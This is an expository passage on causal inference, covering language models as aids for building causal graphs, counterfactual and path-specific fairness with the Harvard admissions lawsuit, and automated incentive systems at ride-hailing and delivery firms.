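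A reviewer's score has to account for false alarms. Suppose a graph has 66 pairs of variables and three planted errors, and a reviewer challenges 15 pairs, including two of the errors. Challenging 15 pairs at random would catch 0.7 errors on average, so the reviewer did about three times as well as chance. But 13 of the 15 challenges were mistaken, and someone would have to investigate all of them. The organisers should also record whether the errors the reviewer found would have changed the decision.

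Such a trial could also compare ways of presenting the assumptions, such as a picture or a list of questions in plain words. If reviewers found a planted error 50% of the time with one format and 70% with the other, about 90 reviewers per format would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers would have to know the subject, because the general public can't say how an agency chose its participants, and it would be difficult to find 180 people who do.

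Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones experts actually make. A harder test would use observational studies that predict the result of a trial still in progress, like the studies of the diabetes drugs. Before the trial ended, reviewers would say which assumption they doubted and whether they thought it made the estimate too high or too low. They could not already know the result, and nobody would have to plant errors.

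## Can language models state or check the assumptions?

Reviewers who know the subject are hard to find, and checking every pair of variables in a graph can take them hours. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer questions about all the pairs in minutes. Researchers have tried using language models to suggest variables that a graph leaves out, judge arrows, criticise a graph that people drew, and carry out most of an analysis. A model's training text contains a great deal about unemployment and training courses, but probably nothing about how the caseworkers at a particular agency chose participants.

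### Knowledge of causes or memory of the answers?

In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on standard questions about cause and effect. *CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models did extremely well on test questions with known answers. It also cites a study by Jin and colleagues in which models had to work out causes from statements about correlations alone and did about as well as chance. The early success therefore seems to have depended on what the training text contained about the variables.

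That text may have included the test answers. Many studies test models on graphs from BNLearn, a public collection of well-known examples, mostly from around the 1990s. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 only the name of a graph and asked for its variables. For three of six graphs, GPT-4 listed every variable correctly. Nobody could deduce those lists from names such as "Child" and "Alarm", so GPT-4 had almost certainly memorised them. Given the variables as well, it reproduced every arrow in three small graphs. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because general knowledge is enough to draw some arrows, such as the one from smoking to cancer.

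Srivastava and colleagues call for new tests based on graphs that experts published after a model's training ended. They collected four such graphs and tested GPT-4-era models on them. The models did best when asked what each variable affects, one variable at a time. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's arrows that are correct with the share of all correct arrows that the model drew. A perfect score is 1.

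| Graph | Variables | Model alone | Best method using data alone | Model and data (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Complications of COVID-19 | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On a BNLearn graph of similar size to the first three, the same questioning method scored 0.93. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but the new graphs may also be harder. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn. A model could therefore lose points for an arrow that only one expert had drawn.

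The kind of error a model makes matters more to a reviewer than its score. For COVID-19 in the lungs, the model's results correspond to ten arrows, nine of which are among the 20 in the experts' graph, so it left out 11. Because a missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, a reviewer shouldn't treat a model's failure to mention an effect as evidence that there is none.

Combining the language model with data raised the number of correct arrows to 16, but the resulting graph also had nine wrong ones. The method lets a discovery program add arrows to the model's graph but not remove any, so the model's wrong arrows remain. Where Srivastava and colleagues had no real data, they simulated records from the experts' graph, which guaranteed that the data and the experts agreed.

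### Suggesting variables and criticising a graph

CausalChat lets people question GPT-4 about a causal graph while they edit it. For each pair of variables, it prompts GPT-4 to rate ten statements from 1 to 4, five in each causal direction, such as "higher A causes lower B". A chart shows the ratings side by side so that users can spot contradictions. Users can also ask for confounders, mediators and other influences on a variable, each with a reason.

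Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional epidemiologist who doubts an arrow from education to the rate at which doctors dispense opioids. GPT-4 rates the effect as weak in both directions and suggests socioeconomic status as a confounder, because it influences education and gives people better access to places that prescribe opioids. This suggestion would help a reviewer who had forgotten socioeconomic status, and checking whether it makes sense takes little time.

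In another example, they asked GPT-4 about the effect of poor access to healthy food on violent crime. It listed substance abuse as a confounder and gave a plausible explanation. When asked for mediators of the same effect, it listed substance abuse again. Whether to adjust for substance abuse depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator. It could be each at different times, like search effort before and during the course, but a user who asked only one of the questions would see only one answer, with a convincing reason for it.

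This problem arises partly because the questions present the effect as a fact and ask what else is involved. When Zhang and colleagues asked how poor health could lead to a *longer* life, GPT-4 called the idea counterintuitive but still listed ways it could happen, such as better access to health care. For the jobseekers, a model could probably argue persuasively for either direction of the arrow between search effort and the programme.

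Zhang and colleagues also tried the tool with three experts from their own university, in health policy, exposure science and environmental epidemiology. All three had a solid background in causal inference. After an introduction by video call, each had to correct a graph of opioid deaths and then suggest further factors. Two connections in the graph had no direction, and one arrow pointed the wrong way. The reversed arrow makes this similar to a trial with planted errors, but the experts knew that the graph needed correcting, and three people are too few to measure how often the tool helps or misleads.

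### Several experts made from one model

If one answer from a model is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several times. Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, do this with a method called Tree-Query. For each pair of variables, it asks four kinds of question:

1. Is there a back-door path between them?
2. Are they independent?
3. Do they have a hidden common cause?
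4. Which one affects the other?

A panel of "experts" votes on each answer. The experts are the same language model with different instructions, for example to focus on interventions or on statistical independence.

The method then tests how firmly the panel holds its answer. Three more prompted characters, called Contrarian, Deceiver and Hater, argue for the opposite conclusion, and the panel answers again. If p is the share of runs that gave the majority answer at first, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares that still give it after each counterargument, then

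confidence = (2p − 1) × (1 − average of |pⱼ − p| / p)

Suppose nine of ten runs answer yes, and the counterarguments reduce the number of yes answers to six, six and three. The confidence is 0.8 × (1 − 0.44), or about 0.44. If all ten runs answer yes and no counterargument changes that, the confidence is 1, even if the answer is false.

Ding and colleagues tested four small models: Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B. With a single question per pair, the best model's graphs were on average 52 changes away from the correct ones. Tree-Query reduced this to 31, and the other models improved by a similar amount. The test graphs were public, but the large number of errors suggests that these models had not memorised them. Larger models may do better with either method.

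Ding and colleagues also prove that the method approaches certainty as the number of experts grows, provided each expert is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. The second condition is unlikely to hold when the experts are one model given different instructions. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong. If five independent reviewers with this error rate all agree, they are wrong only about 1.4% of the time, but if the five are copies that always make the same mistakes, they are wrong 30% of the time. Real panels made from one model fall somewhere in between, and a vote doesn't show how close they are to either case. Models from different companies may not be independent either, because they learn from much of the same text.

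A case study in the same paper shows how this could mislead a reviewer. When the list of variables contained only diet and weight, Tree-Query's confidence in a hidden confounder was 0.67. After Ding and colleagues added exercise and basal metabolic rate, that confidence fell to 0.03. But a diabetes diagnosis could still be a hidden confounder, because it could lead people to change their diet and to take medicines that affect weight. A reviewer who relied on the 0.03 might stop looking for such confounders.

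### Reconciling a model's claims with data

Another approach is to give data priority over the language model's claims. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, give a language model the names and descriptions of the variables, but no data, and ask which arrows must exist and which are impossible. They ask five times and keep only the claims that appear in all five answers. Independence tests on the data determine which variables are connected. The model's claims can set the direction of a connection but can't add a connection.

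A program then looks for contradictions, using a form of logic in which one claim can count as an argument against another. For instance, one test may find that education and race are independent, while another finds them independent among people with the same occupation. If education and race both affect occupation, the second result must be wrong, because occupation is a collider. The program drops the least certain test results until the remaining ones fit some graph.

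To keep the model from relying on whole graphs it had memorised, Li and Russo generated 54 random graphs and filled them with causes and effects from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from web pages. The table gives the average number of changes needed to correct each graph when they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Variables | Model alone | Data alone | Data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
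| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The model helped a lot with the smallest graphs and very little with the largest. These gains may be overstated, because another language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the correct graph. Also, a graph counted as correct if its arrows matched claims on the web, which is where language models get much of their training text.

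The data are also less able to correct the model's errors than the design suggests. Once the tests leave a connection in place, the program treats the model's unanimous claim about its direction as fact and drops any other test results that conflict with it. When the model's claims were mostly wrong and the test results mostly right, adding the claims lowered the F1 score by 0.12 on average. With the original jobseeker records, no test could have contradicted a wrong claim about the disputed arrow.

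*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. Several discovery programs analyse random samples of the data, and the method averages how often each program finds a given arrow. It uses the language model only when that average is close to the threshold for accepting the arrow. The model then scores each program's credibility from 0 to 10, and the method weights the average by those scores. If three programs find an arrow in 80%, 50% and 20% of samples, the plain average is 50%. With scores of 8, 1 and 1, the weighted average is 71%.

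The result always falls between the programs' lowest and highest figures, so the referee can't introduce an arrow that none of them found. But it receives the variables' names and a list of which programs support the arrow, and its instructions include judging whether the arrow is plausible. It could therefore favor an arrow indirectly by giving high scores to the programs that found it.

### Supplying effect sizes

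A language model that gets the arrows in a causal graph right may still give poor numerical estimates. Yamaoka and colleagues found that answers changed from run to run. They also compared estimates from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 with published values for seven graphs, and no model was best on all of them. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the most consistent but generally less accurate, so getting the same number repeatedly does not guarantee that it is accurate.

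They also added a false arrow to a graph of household spending, in four places. By their main measure of error, three of the models gave worse estimates every time. GPT-5.4's estimates improved every time, and its error fell by about half in three of the four cases. An expert who understood the effects should not do better with a wrong graph, so the improvement is hard to interpret as a sign that GPT-5.4 understood them. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using language models to estimate effects for real clinical decisions.

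### A graph for every hospital patient

Some problems need so many graphs that people could not draw them all. A hospital that wants to shorten patients' stays might consider faster scans or earlier discharge planning, but what delays one patient may not delay another. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build a separate graph for each patient from the hospital's records. G-computation simulates an action by recalculating each variable in turn from its causes.

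Here the variables are events, such as ordering a scan or meeting a social worker. Each event happens after all of its direct causes, plus a waiting time. The simulation has three steps:

1. Events that the change does not affect keep their recorded times.
2. The language model supplies new times for events that the change affects directly.
3. A statistical method or another language model predicts the waiting times for everything that follows.

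Suppose a patient can leave five hours after both a heart scan report and a physiotherapist's approval have arrived. The report arrives at hour 72 and the approval at hour 60, so the patient leaves at hour 77. If the report arrived at hour 24, the patient would still wait for the approval and leave at hour 65, saving 12 hours. If the graph had no arrow from the physiotherapist's approval to discharge, the estimated saving would be 48 hours.

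Vossler and colleagues applied the method to 11 possible changes at a public hospital in San Francisco. GPT-5-mini built 1,531 graphs, averaging 14 events and 21 arrows, for about 14 cents each. GPT-5 predicted the waiting times with an average error of 24 hours, compared with 28 hours from assuming no wait. Escalating unanswered requests for services such as physiotherapy and social work after 12 hours had the largest estimated benefit.

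Five members of the hospital's quality improvement team, whose initials match those of five of the paper's authors, reviewed 24 of the graphs, covering two of the 11 changes. They endorsed 92% and 94% of the arrows that GPT-5-mini had drawn into events downstream of the change. GPT-5-mini had found 80% and 86% of the arrows that the reviewers thought belonged there. Reviewers who checked the same cases agreed with each other over 80% of the time.

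This is closer to real use than most tests of language models, but it may overstate the agreement. The reviewers corrected the model's graph while looking at its reasons and supporting quotations, instead of drawing their own graph first. They could add or remove arrows but not events, so they couldn't add an important event that the model had left out. Vossler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption that the graphs are correct.

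The corrections changed the estimated time saved in 5 of the 24 cases, and some of the changes were large. For faster scans, the estimates before and after correction differed by an average of 8.1 hours across 12 patients. At most four of these patients' estimates changed, so those changes averaged at least 24 hours. An average difference of 8 hours is large compared with the hospital-wide estimate for faster scans, which is about 20 hours per eligible patient, but with so few patients the true average difference could be close to zero. If the remaining graphs are similar, corrections would change between 7% and 42% of the estimates.

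Four clinicians separately reviewed the results. They ranked the top three changes from experience, and two gave the same order as the method. This is weak support, because four people ranking at random would produce at least two matches about 13% of the time. Their comments were more informative. They thought the model was often too optimistic about how early a social worker could solve a patient's problems, and they found the charts of individual patients particularly useful for judging whether a change would help.

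The language models did much of this analysis, from deciding which patients were eligible to summarising when each change saved time. An earlier analysis with language models had identified the delays the changes were meant to address. People still had to define each change and its exceptions, check the output and decide what to implement. They also have to consider that the method treats patients separately, so it doesn't count the delay to one patient when another gets the scanner first. Vossler and colleagues therefore describe the estimates as an upper bound if resources are limited. To find out whether a change saves the predicted time, a hospital would have to try it, ideally in randomly chosen wards.

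### Bringing a model into a review

The hospital's method has an advantage over most of the other tests because it gives the model documents about the case. The employment agency could give a model its assignment rules and caseworkers' notes, and ask it to quote every passage that explains why someone got a place. A caseworker can check a quotation much more easily than a general claim about jobseekers. But the notes may not contain the real reason if caseworkers chose people who seemed motivated and never wrote that down.

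Reviewers should list the influences they can think of before they see the model's suggestions. They can then ask someone who could know whether each new suggestion is right. If the model suggests that childcare affected both enrolment and employment, the agency can ask caseworkers whether parents turned down places because of childcare. If the direction of an arrow is disputed, reviewers can ask the model to give the best argument for each direction and say what record would distinguish them.

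The agency should keep the questions, the answers and the exact version of the language model with the graph. Most of these studies used small or older models, and a newer one may be much better at naming confounders. The agency could test this by giving it old graphs with errors that staff have since confirmed, including some graphs from internal records that were never public.

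## What moral judgements does a causal model of people contain?

Caseworkers can tell the employment agency whether they considered search effort when they assigned places. But an agency that wants to treat men and women fairly also has to decide whether it is fair to turn people down because they can't attend a full-day course, and it can't settle that with records or experiments.

Suppose the agency offers places only to people who are available full time, and that 80% of men and 60% of women are available. Caseworkers offer a place to 75% of the available men and 70% of the available women. So 60% of all men and 42% of all women get an offer, a gap of 18 percentage points. If caseworkers had made offers to available women at the same rate as to available men, 45% of all women would have got an offer and the gap would have been 15 points.

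Two managers can agree on every arrow in the graph and every number in the records and still disagree about how unfairly the agency treats women. One who thinks availability is a legitimate requirement will put the unfairness at 3 points, while one who thinks a public agency shouldn't turn people away for looking after children will put it at 18.

### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols,

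P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected trait, such as race or sex, a is the person's actual group, and a′ is another group. X is everything else on record, and Ŷ is the prediction or decision. Both sides of the equation concern the same person. To compare the two sides, an analyst uses the person's record to infer the hidden characteristics that the trait does not affect, changes the trait, and recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph.

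"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score for car colour equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 for members of that group. A member with a score of 5 has an aggressiveness of 3, and would have scored 3 in the other group. An insurer that charges by colour alone therefore charges this driver more because of race, although race appears nowhere in its formula. If the insurer subtracts 2 from the scores of group members, the driver pays the same either way, so under these causal assumptions the fair formula has to use race.

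The result depends on which counterfactual the insurer considers. Suppose members of the group buy red cars only because they live where dealers stock them. If this driver had belonged to the other group and lived elsewhere, the score would have been 3. If the driver had belonged to the other group but lived at the same address, the score would still have been 5, and the corrected formula would have charged the driver more. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that people must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider before the definition means anything.

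An accurate prediction can also be unfair by this definition. Kusner and colleagues describe a bank whose customers sometimes default on loans because prejudiced employers refused to hire them. Race then affects who defaults, so a bank that predicted defaults perfectly would still violate counterfactual fairness by acting on its predictions. Whether banks should pay for other people's prejudice is a moral judgement, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that making them pay may seem unfair.

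The simplest way to meet the definition is to use only variables that the trait doesn't affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex influenced earlier grades and admission test scores, so they could not use those grades or scores directly. In one version they assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", affects all the grades and scores, and inferred it from each student's record. In another they used the part of the grades and scores that race and sex do not explain. Typical prediction errors in the two versions were 5% to 6% larger than in a model that used all the variables, including race and sex.

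The law school graph has no arrow from race to knowledge. But if some applicants went to worse schools because of their race, they may know less when they apply, in which case race does affect knowledge. Leaving out the arrow would then be correct only if "knowledge" meant what these applicants would have known with equal schooling. A law school has to decide whether to admit applicants based on what they would have known or what they know now.

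Claims about individuals are also harder to test than claims about averages. Suppose researchers randomly put male or female names on job applications, and half of the applications with each kind of name lead to an interview. This result is consistent with an employer who ignores names. It is also consistent with an employer who would interview half of the applicants only if they had a male name and the other half only if they had a female name, in which case the name decides every outcome. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable generally can't refute the equations behind such counterfactuals, and describe the untested parts of a model as conjectures.

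### Choosing the acceptable routes

Under the basic form of counterfactual fairness, every route from the trait to the decision counts as unfair. In a path-specific version, someone decides which routes are acceptable. The analyst then imagines changing the trait but leaves the variables on the acceptable routes at their actual values.

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared when men and women were compared within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Sex affected which department people applied to, which in turn affected their chance of admission.

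Kusner and colleagues judge this route acceptable because applicants choose their department freely, and they say that free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led to the difference. Someone who believes that schools steer girls away from mathematics could accept the same graph but reject that judgement. Which routes people accept also depends on facts. If the university found that advisers had told women not to apply to certain departments, few people would still call the choice free.

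*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models make the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness explicit. This helps only if the people who draw the graph also publish which routes they accepted and why. If the agency reported only that its software passed a path-specific test, readers would not know that the agency had classed availability as acceptable, or that this choice accounts for 15 of the 18 points.

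### When hidden confounding undoes the guarantee

A decision rule that is fair according to one graph may be unfair if the graph is wrong. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how quickly the fairness guarantee weakens. They reused the law school data, with a graph in which race affects both earlier grades and test scores, and grades affect test scores. Their predictor uses only the parts of the grades and test scores that the model's equations leave unexplained.

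If the graph is right, race does not influence the remainders. But a hidden common cause, such as skill at taking exams, might raise both grades and scores. The fitted equations would then be wrong, and the remainders might depend on race.

Kilbertus and colleagues represent the hidden cause as a correlation between the two remainders. For each strength of correlation, they refit the equations, calculate what each student's grades and scores would have been if the student were of a different race, and feed these into the original predictor. If the guarantee held, no prediction would change. They call the average squared change "counterfactual unfairness". As in other sensitivity analyses, experts then have to judge whether confounding could plausibly be strong enough to matter.

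They also applied the method to a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both datasets, unfairness jumped as soon as they allowed a little confounding, then changed slowly, and jumped again when the correlation was very strong. They suspect that both jumps in the law school data are artefacts, the first caused by a slightly wrong model and the second by numerical instability.

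At every strength of confounding, the predictor scored as less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one using all the variables and the other using all except race. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured the distance from the supposedly fair predictions, not how much the predictions change when a student's race changes. An ordinary predictor can therefore score badly just because it differs from a predictor whose own fairness is in question.

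This kind of confounding would do no harm if all the effects in the law school graph were linear, because the miscalculated remainders would still be mixtures of influences unrelated to race. A reviewer therefore needs to ask whether the effects are linear as well as whether any causes are missing. The method takes the direction of every arrow as given, so it would not reveal a variable placed on the wrong side of the decision.

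### Harvard's personal rating

Judges faced these questions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, a lawsuit filed in 2014 that claimed Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants on academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the best rating. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019), more than 60% of Asian American applicants received a 1 or 2 for academic work, compared with 46% of white applicants. For personal qualities, 18% of Asian American applicants and 22.6% of white applicants received a 1 or 2. Alumni interviewers gave the two groups strong personal ratings about equally often.

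Each side hired an economist to estimate how being Asian American rather than white affected the chance of admission. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University worked for the plaintiff and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, for Harvard. They agreed to adjust for the academic and extracurricular ratings. They also agreed to leave out the "overall" rating, because Harvard acknowledged that race directly affected it. They disagreed about whether to adjust for the personal rating.

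| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Adjusted for |
| Reason | Race influenced the rating | The rating contains information about character and leadership that no other variable captures |
| Estimated effect of being Asian American on admission | Negative and statistically significant | Negative but not statistically significant |

A hypothetical example shows why both positions are reasonable. A university admits 25% of applicants with a strong personal rating and 5% of the others, regardless of race. Among applicants with equal grades, 22% of white applicants and 18% of Asian American applicants receive strong ratings. The university therefore admits 9.4% of these white applicants and 8.6% of these Asian American applicants, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. Adjusting for the rating reduces the gap to zero.

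The same admissions figures fit different effects of race, depending on why the ratings differ. If officers marked Asian Americans down because of their race, the rating is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides the entire true effect of 0.8 points. If the ratings differ only because the applicants' essays and references differed, the true effect is zero and 0.8 is an exaggeration. If each explanation accounts for half of the difference in ratings, the true effect is 0.4 points.

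Adjusting for a biased rating could even make discrimination look like favouritism. Asian Americans who got a strong rating despite the bias would tend to have better essays than white applicants with the same rating. If essays also helped applicants in ways other than through the rating, Asian Americans would appear to do better than white applicants with equal ratings. The rating would be a collider of race and essay quality as well as a mediator.

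The court wrote that analysts should generally leave out variables that race affects, because including them dilutes the estimated effect of race, but that leaving them out also discards relevant information. It then considered whether race had influenced the personal rating. Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant, excluding recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other special groups, had a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating and would have had a 21.6% chance without any racial preference. Harvard offered no competing model, and the court accepted that the other recorded characteristics did not fully explain the lower ratings.

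But the court thought that Arcidiacono's figures probably overstated the direct effect of race. His model didn't include the content of essays, and admissions officers had testified credibly that they did not use race in the personal rating. Teachers and counsellors also wrote somewhat weaker references for Asian Americans. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had very strong references, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. The court concluded that references and other differences between applicants probably explained most of the gap in personal ratings. It accepted that unconscious bias might have had a slight effect and that nobody had fully explained the gap.

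Part of this reasoning is a moral judgement about which causal routes Harvard is responsible for. If teachers described Asian American pupils less warmly because of their race, race affected admission through the references. The court held that Harvard's officers were not responsible for that route, and counted an effect as directly caused by race only if it arose inside Harvard's admissions process. Under the basic definition of counterfactual fairness, the decision would be unfair to the applicant wherever the bias arose. The court's approach suits the question of what Harvard did wrong, while the basic definition is closer to an applicant's question of whether they lost a place because of their race.

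According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed* (2019), Judge Allison Burroughs called both economists' models viable but preferred a modified version of Card's, which showed no statistically significant penalty for Asian Americans. The models differed in how they treated the personal rating and in which applicants they included. Arcidiacono preferred to leave out recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on a special-interest list. The court thought leaving them out distorted the analysis.

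Harvard Magazine's *Full Report* (2019) quotes another finding, that the plaintiff had not presented a single application showing discriminatory hostility. Reviewing individual applications is a poor way to detect a small average effect. At the invented university, a biased rating would deny a place to 80 of every 10,000 Asian American applicants, and the files of those 80 might look no different from the files of applicants whom the officers had rated fairly.

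In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against Harvard, but it did not need to decide which economist was right about adjusting for the personal rating. Harvard openly considered race in admissions, and the majority held this unlawful partly because Harvard's goals were too vague for courts to measure and the practice had no end point.

### Can anyone isolate the effect of race or sex?

Card and Arcidiacono both assumed that there is an effect of race that a good enough model could separate from everything else about an applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. They argue against modularity, the assumption that an intervention leaves a model's other mechanisms unchanged.

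Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. A causal graph might contain the variable "Catholic" and arrows from it to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection of Christ. If the arrows are separate mechanisms, an analyst could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, because such practices and beliefs are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than its causes or effects.

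They argue that the same is true of sex as a social category. The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. To estimate the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines men and women applying to the same departments. In a world where that was normal, sex would mean something different, so the analyst may learn little about discrimination in this world from the effect of sex in that one.

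They also ask why discrimination by sex is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind. But society doesn't assign people careers, incomes or respect by their earlobes, so the officer would not be adding to a wider pattern. The same arrow from sex to admission is worse because society also treats women differently in other ways. They argue that an analyst who removes those patterns to isolate the effect of sex also removes what makes the effect discriminatory. They recommend diagrams of what makes up a social category, which people could use to debate which treatment is wrong.

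Kusner and colleagues defended the opposite view three years earlier. They consider it counterproductive to claim that race and sex can't be causes, and treat a change of race in a model as shorthand for many more specific changes. Researchers can make some of those changes. For example, they can change the race or sex that an employer perceives by altering only the name on a job application.

The employment agency could test its caseworkers this way by showing them files of people who are available full time, each with a randomly chosen male or female name, and comparing how often they offer a place. It would need about 1,250 files with each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between offer rates of 75% and 70%.

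Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such studies contain the same mistake. A female name may lead a caseworker to expect problems with childcare, so the experiment doesn't isolate sex from its social meaning. This hardly matters to the agency, which wants to know whether caseworkers treat files differently when they are identical except for the name, and an expectation about childcare is one reason they might.

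The agency could also study a particular mechanism without asking what would happen if a person's sex were different. For example, it could offer the course in the evening at randomly chosen offices and count how many more women take part. The manager who accepts the full-time requirement and the one who rejects it could both use the result.

The objection is therefore strongest against a single figure for "the effect of sex", especially when an organisation presents that figure as proof of fairness. It is weaker against narrow questions about what a decision-maker sees or what a rule does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't want people to stop using models, but they want people to settle what a category is before measuring discrimination against people in it.

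### Who should make these judgements?

The people who build causal models may not be the right people to decide which routes are fair. In a short commentary, *Implications of causality in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) argues that only a small group of experts can design and interpret such models, and that few others can therefore criticise them. He fears that developers will build in moral assumptions and that communities with little influence will have to deal with the consequences. He wants those communities to take part from the first design onwards. The commentary offers no evidence that participation improves models, but the worry is reasonable, since even many researchers misunderstand what a missing arrow assumes.

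Some tools let people change a model directly. *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, by Russo and Toni, describes a method for neural networks, which are programs that learn to predict by adjusting many numerical weights.

1. The network learns to predict every variable from the others, not just the outcome.
2. The program turns the weights into a causal graph. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if the weight is larger in that direction than in reverse and exceeds a threshold.
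3. An expert deletes arrows that make no sense, or raises the threshold to remove weak ones.
4. The program sets the weights for the missing arrows to zero and trains the network again.
5. The expert looks at the new graph, and the process continues until there is nothing left to change.

Russo and Toni guarantee that the final network uses only the direct connections in the approved graph. They report predictions up to 2.4 times better than those of comparable networks.

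The method is meant for technical experts, not the people the decisions affect, and its guarantee doesn't cover indirect effects. If an expert at the agency deleted the arrow from sex to a place on the course, the network could still use availability, and the 15-point gap would remain. Better predictions would not settle the matter either, because a network trained on the agency's past offers becomes more accurate by imitating them more closely.

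People can judge whether a route is fair without reading a graph. The agency can first separate the factual questions from the moral ones, then ask people about each route in plain words.

| Route from sex to a place on the course | What the agency can find out | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers treat men's and women's files differently | Do offers change when only the name changes? | Very little, since hardly anyone would defend this |
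| Fewer women are available full time | How many would come to an evening course? | May the agency turn people down because they look after children? |
| Women have shorter work histories | Did employers or family duties cause the gaps? | Should the agency make up for disadvantages that it did not cause? |

Caseworkers and analysts can answer the questions in the middle column. The people accountable for the agency's policy should answer those in the last column, after hearing from jobseekers, including some the agency turned down. If they can't agree about availability, the agency can publish both the 3-point and the 18-point figures and state which judgement accounts for the difference.

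## What can go wrong when a causal model acts without review?

The employment agency could settle its factual and moral questions once, then let software decide who gets a place on the course. Some companies already use software that acts automatically on estimated effects.

### Systems that act on estimated effects

The food delivery company DoorDash offers drivers extra money, called peak pay, at busy times and places. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes the software that sets it. The software estimates how much peak pay would increase drivers' hours and shorten deliveries, and how giving one driver several orders would affect delivery times and costs. It then chooses a pay level and a target share of orders to combine for each of nearly half a million pairings of place and time. Staff designed the experiments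 behind the estimates, checked that the results made business sense and compared the new system with the old one. The article doesn't mention a person approving individual decisions.

*Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system at the ride-hailing company Uber. Teams used to divide the budget for driver and rider incentives in spreadsheets, relying on experience and past budgets. Software now does this every week, within a total budget and limits for each city and type of incentive. The calculation also penalises plans that differ a lot from a reference plan. Staff have analysed the recommendations after release and corrected the model.

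*The Incentives Platform at Lyft* (2022) describes how Lyft predicts each rider's or driver's response to a coupon or message and then chooses who gets which. *Scaling up Lyft's Growth via Causal ML and Bandits* (Tang, 2022) also includes advertisements and e-mails. Both are short summaries of what the systems do and don't describe how staff supervise them.

In cloud services, a causal graph can help engineers find the source of a delay. Eulig and colleagues warn that a wrong graph leads to wrong conclusions about interventions, so an engineer might restart a service that was only waiting for another one. They don't describe software that repairs faults by itself.

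Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that when public agencies use algorithms in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, a person typically already makes the final decision. Most of these algorithms predict a risk, and whoever acts on the prediction has to make the causal assumptions.

Harm from a wrong arrow would be hard to document in any of these settings, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the right graph and companies have little reason to publish their failures. The examples of harm below are therefore invented or simulated.

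### One wrong arrow, ten thousand decisions

Suppose the agency handles 10,000 jobseekers a year and has always enrolled half of them, with the results in the original table. About 7,000 find work. The agency now adopts software that treats search effort as a confounder, estimates a benefit of 10 percentage points and enrols everybody. If search effort is a mediator, 6,750 people will find work, compared with 7,250 if there were no programme.

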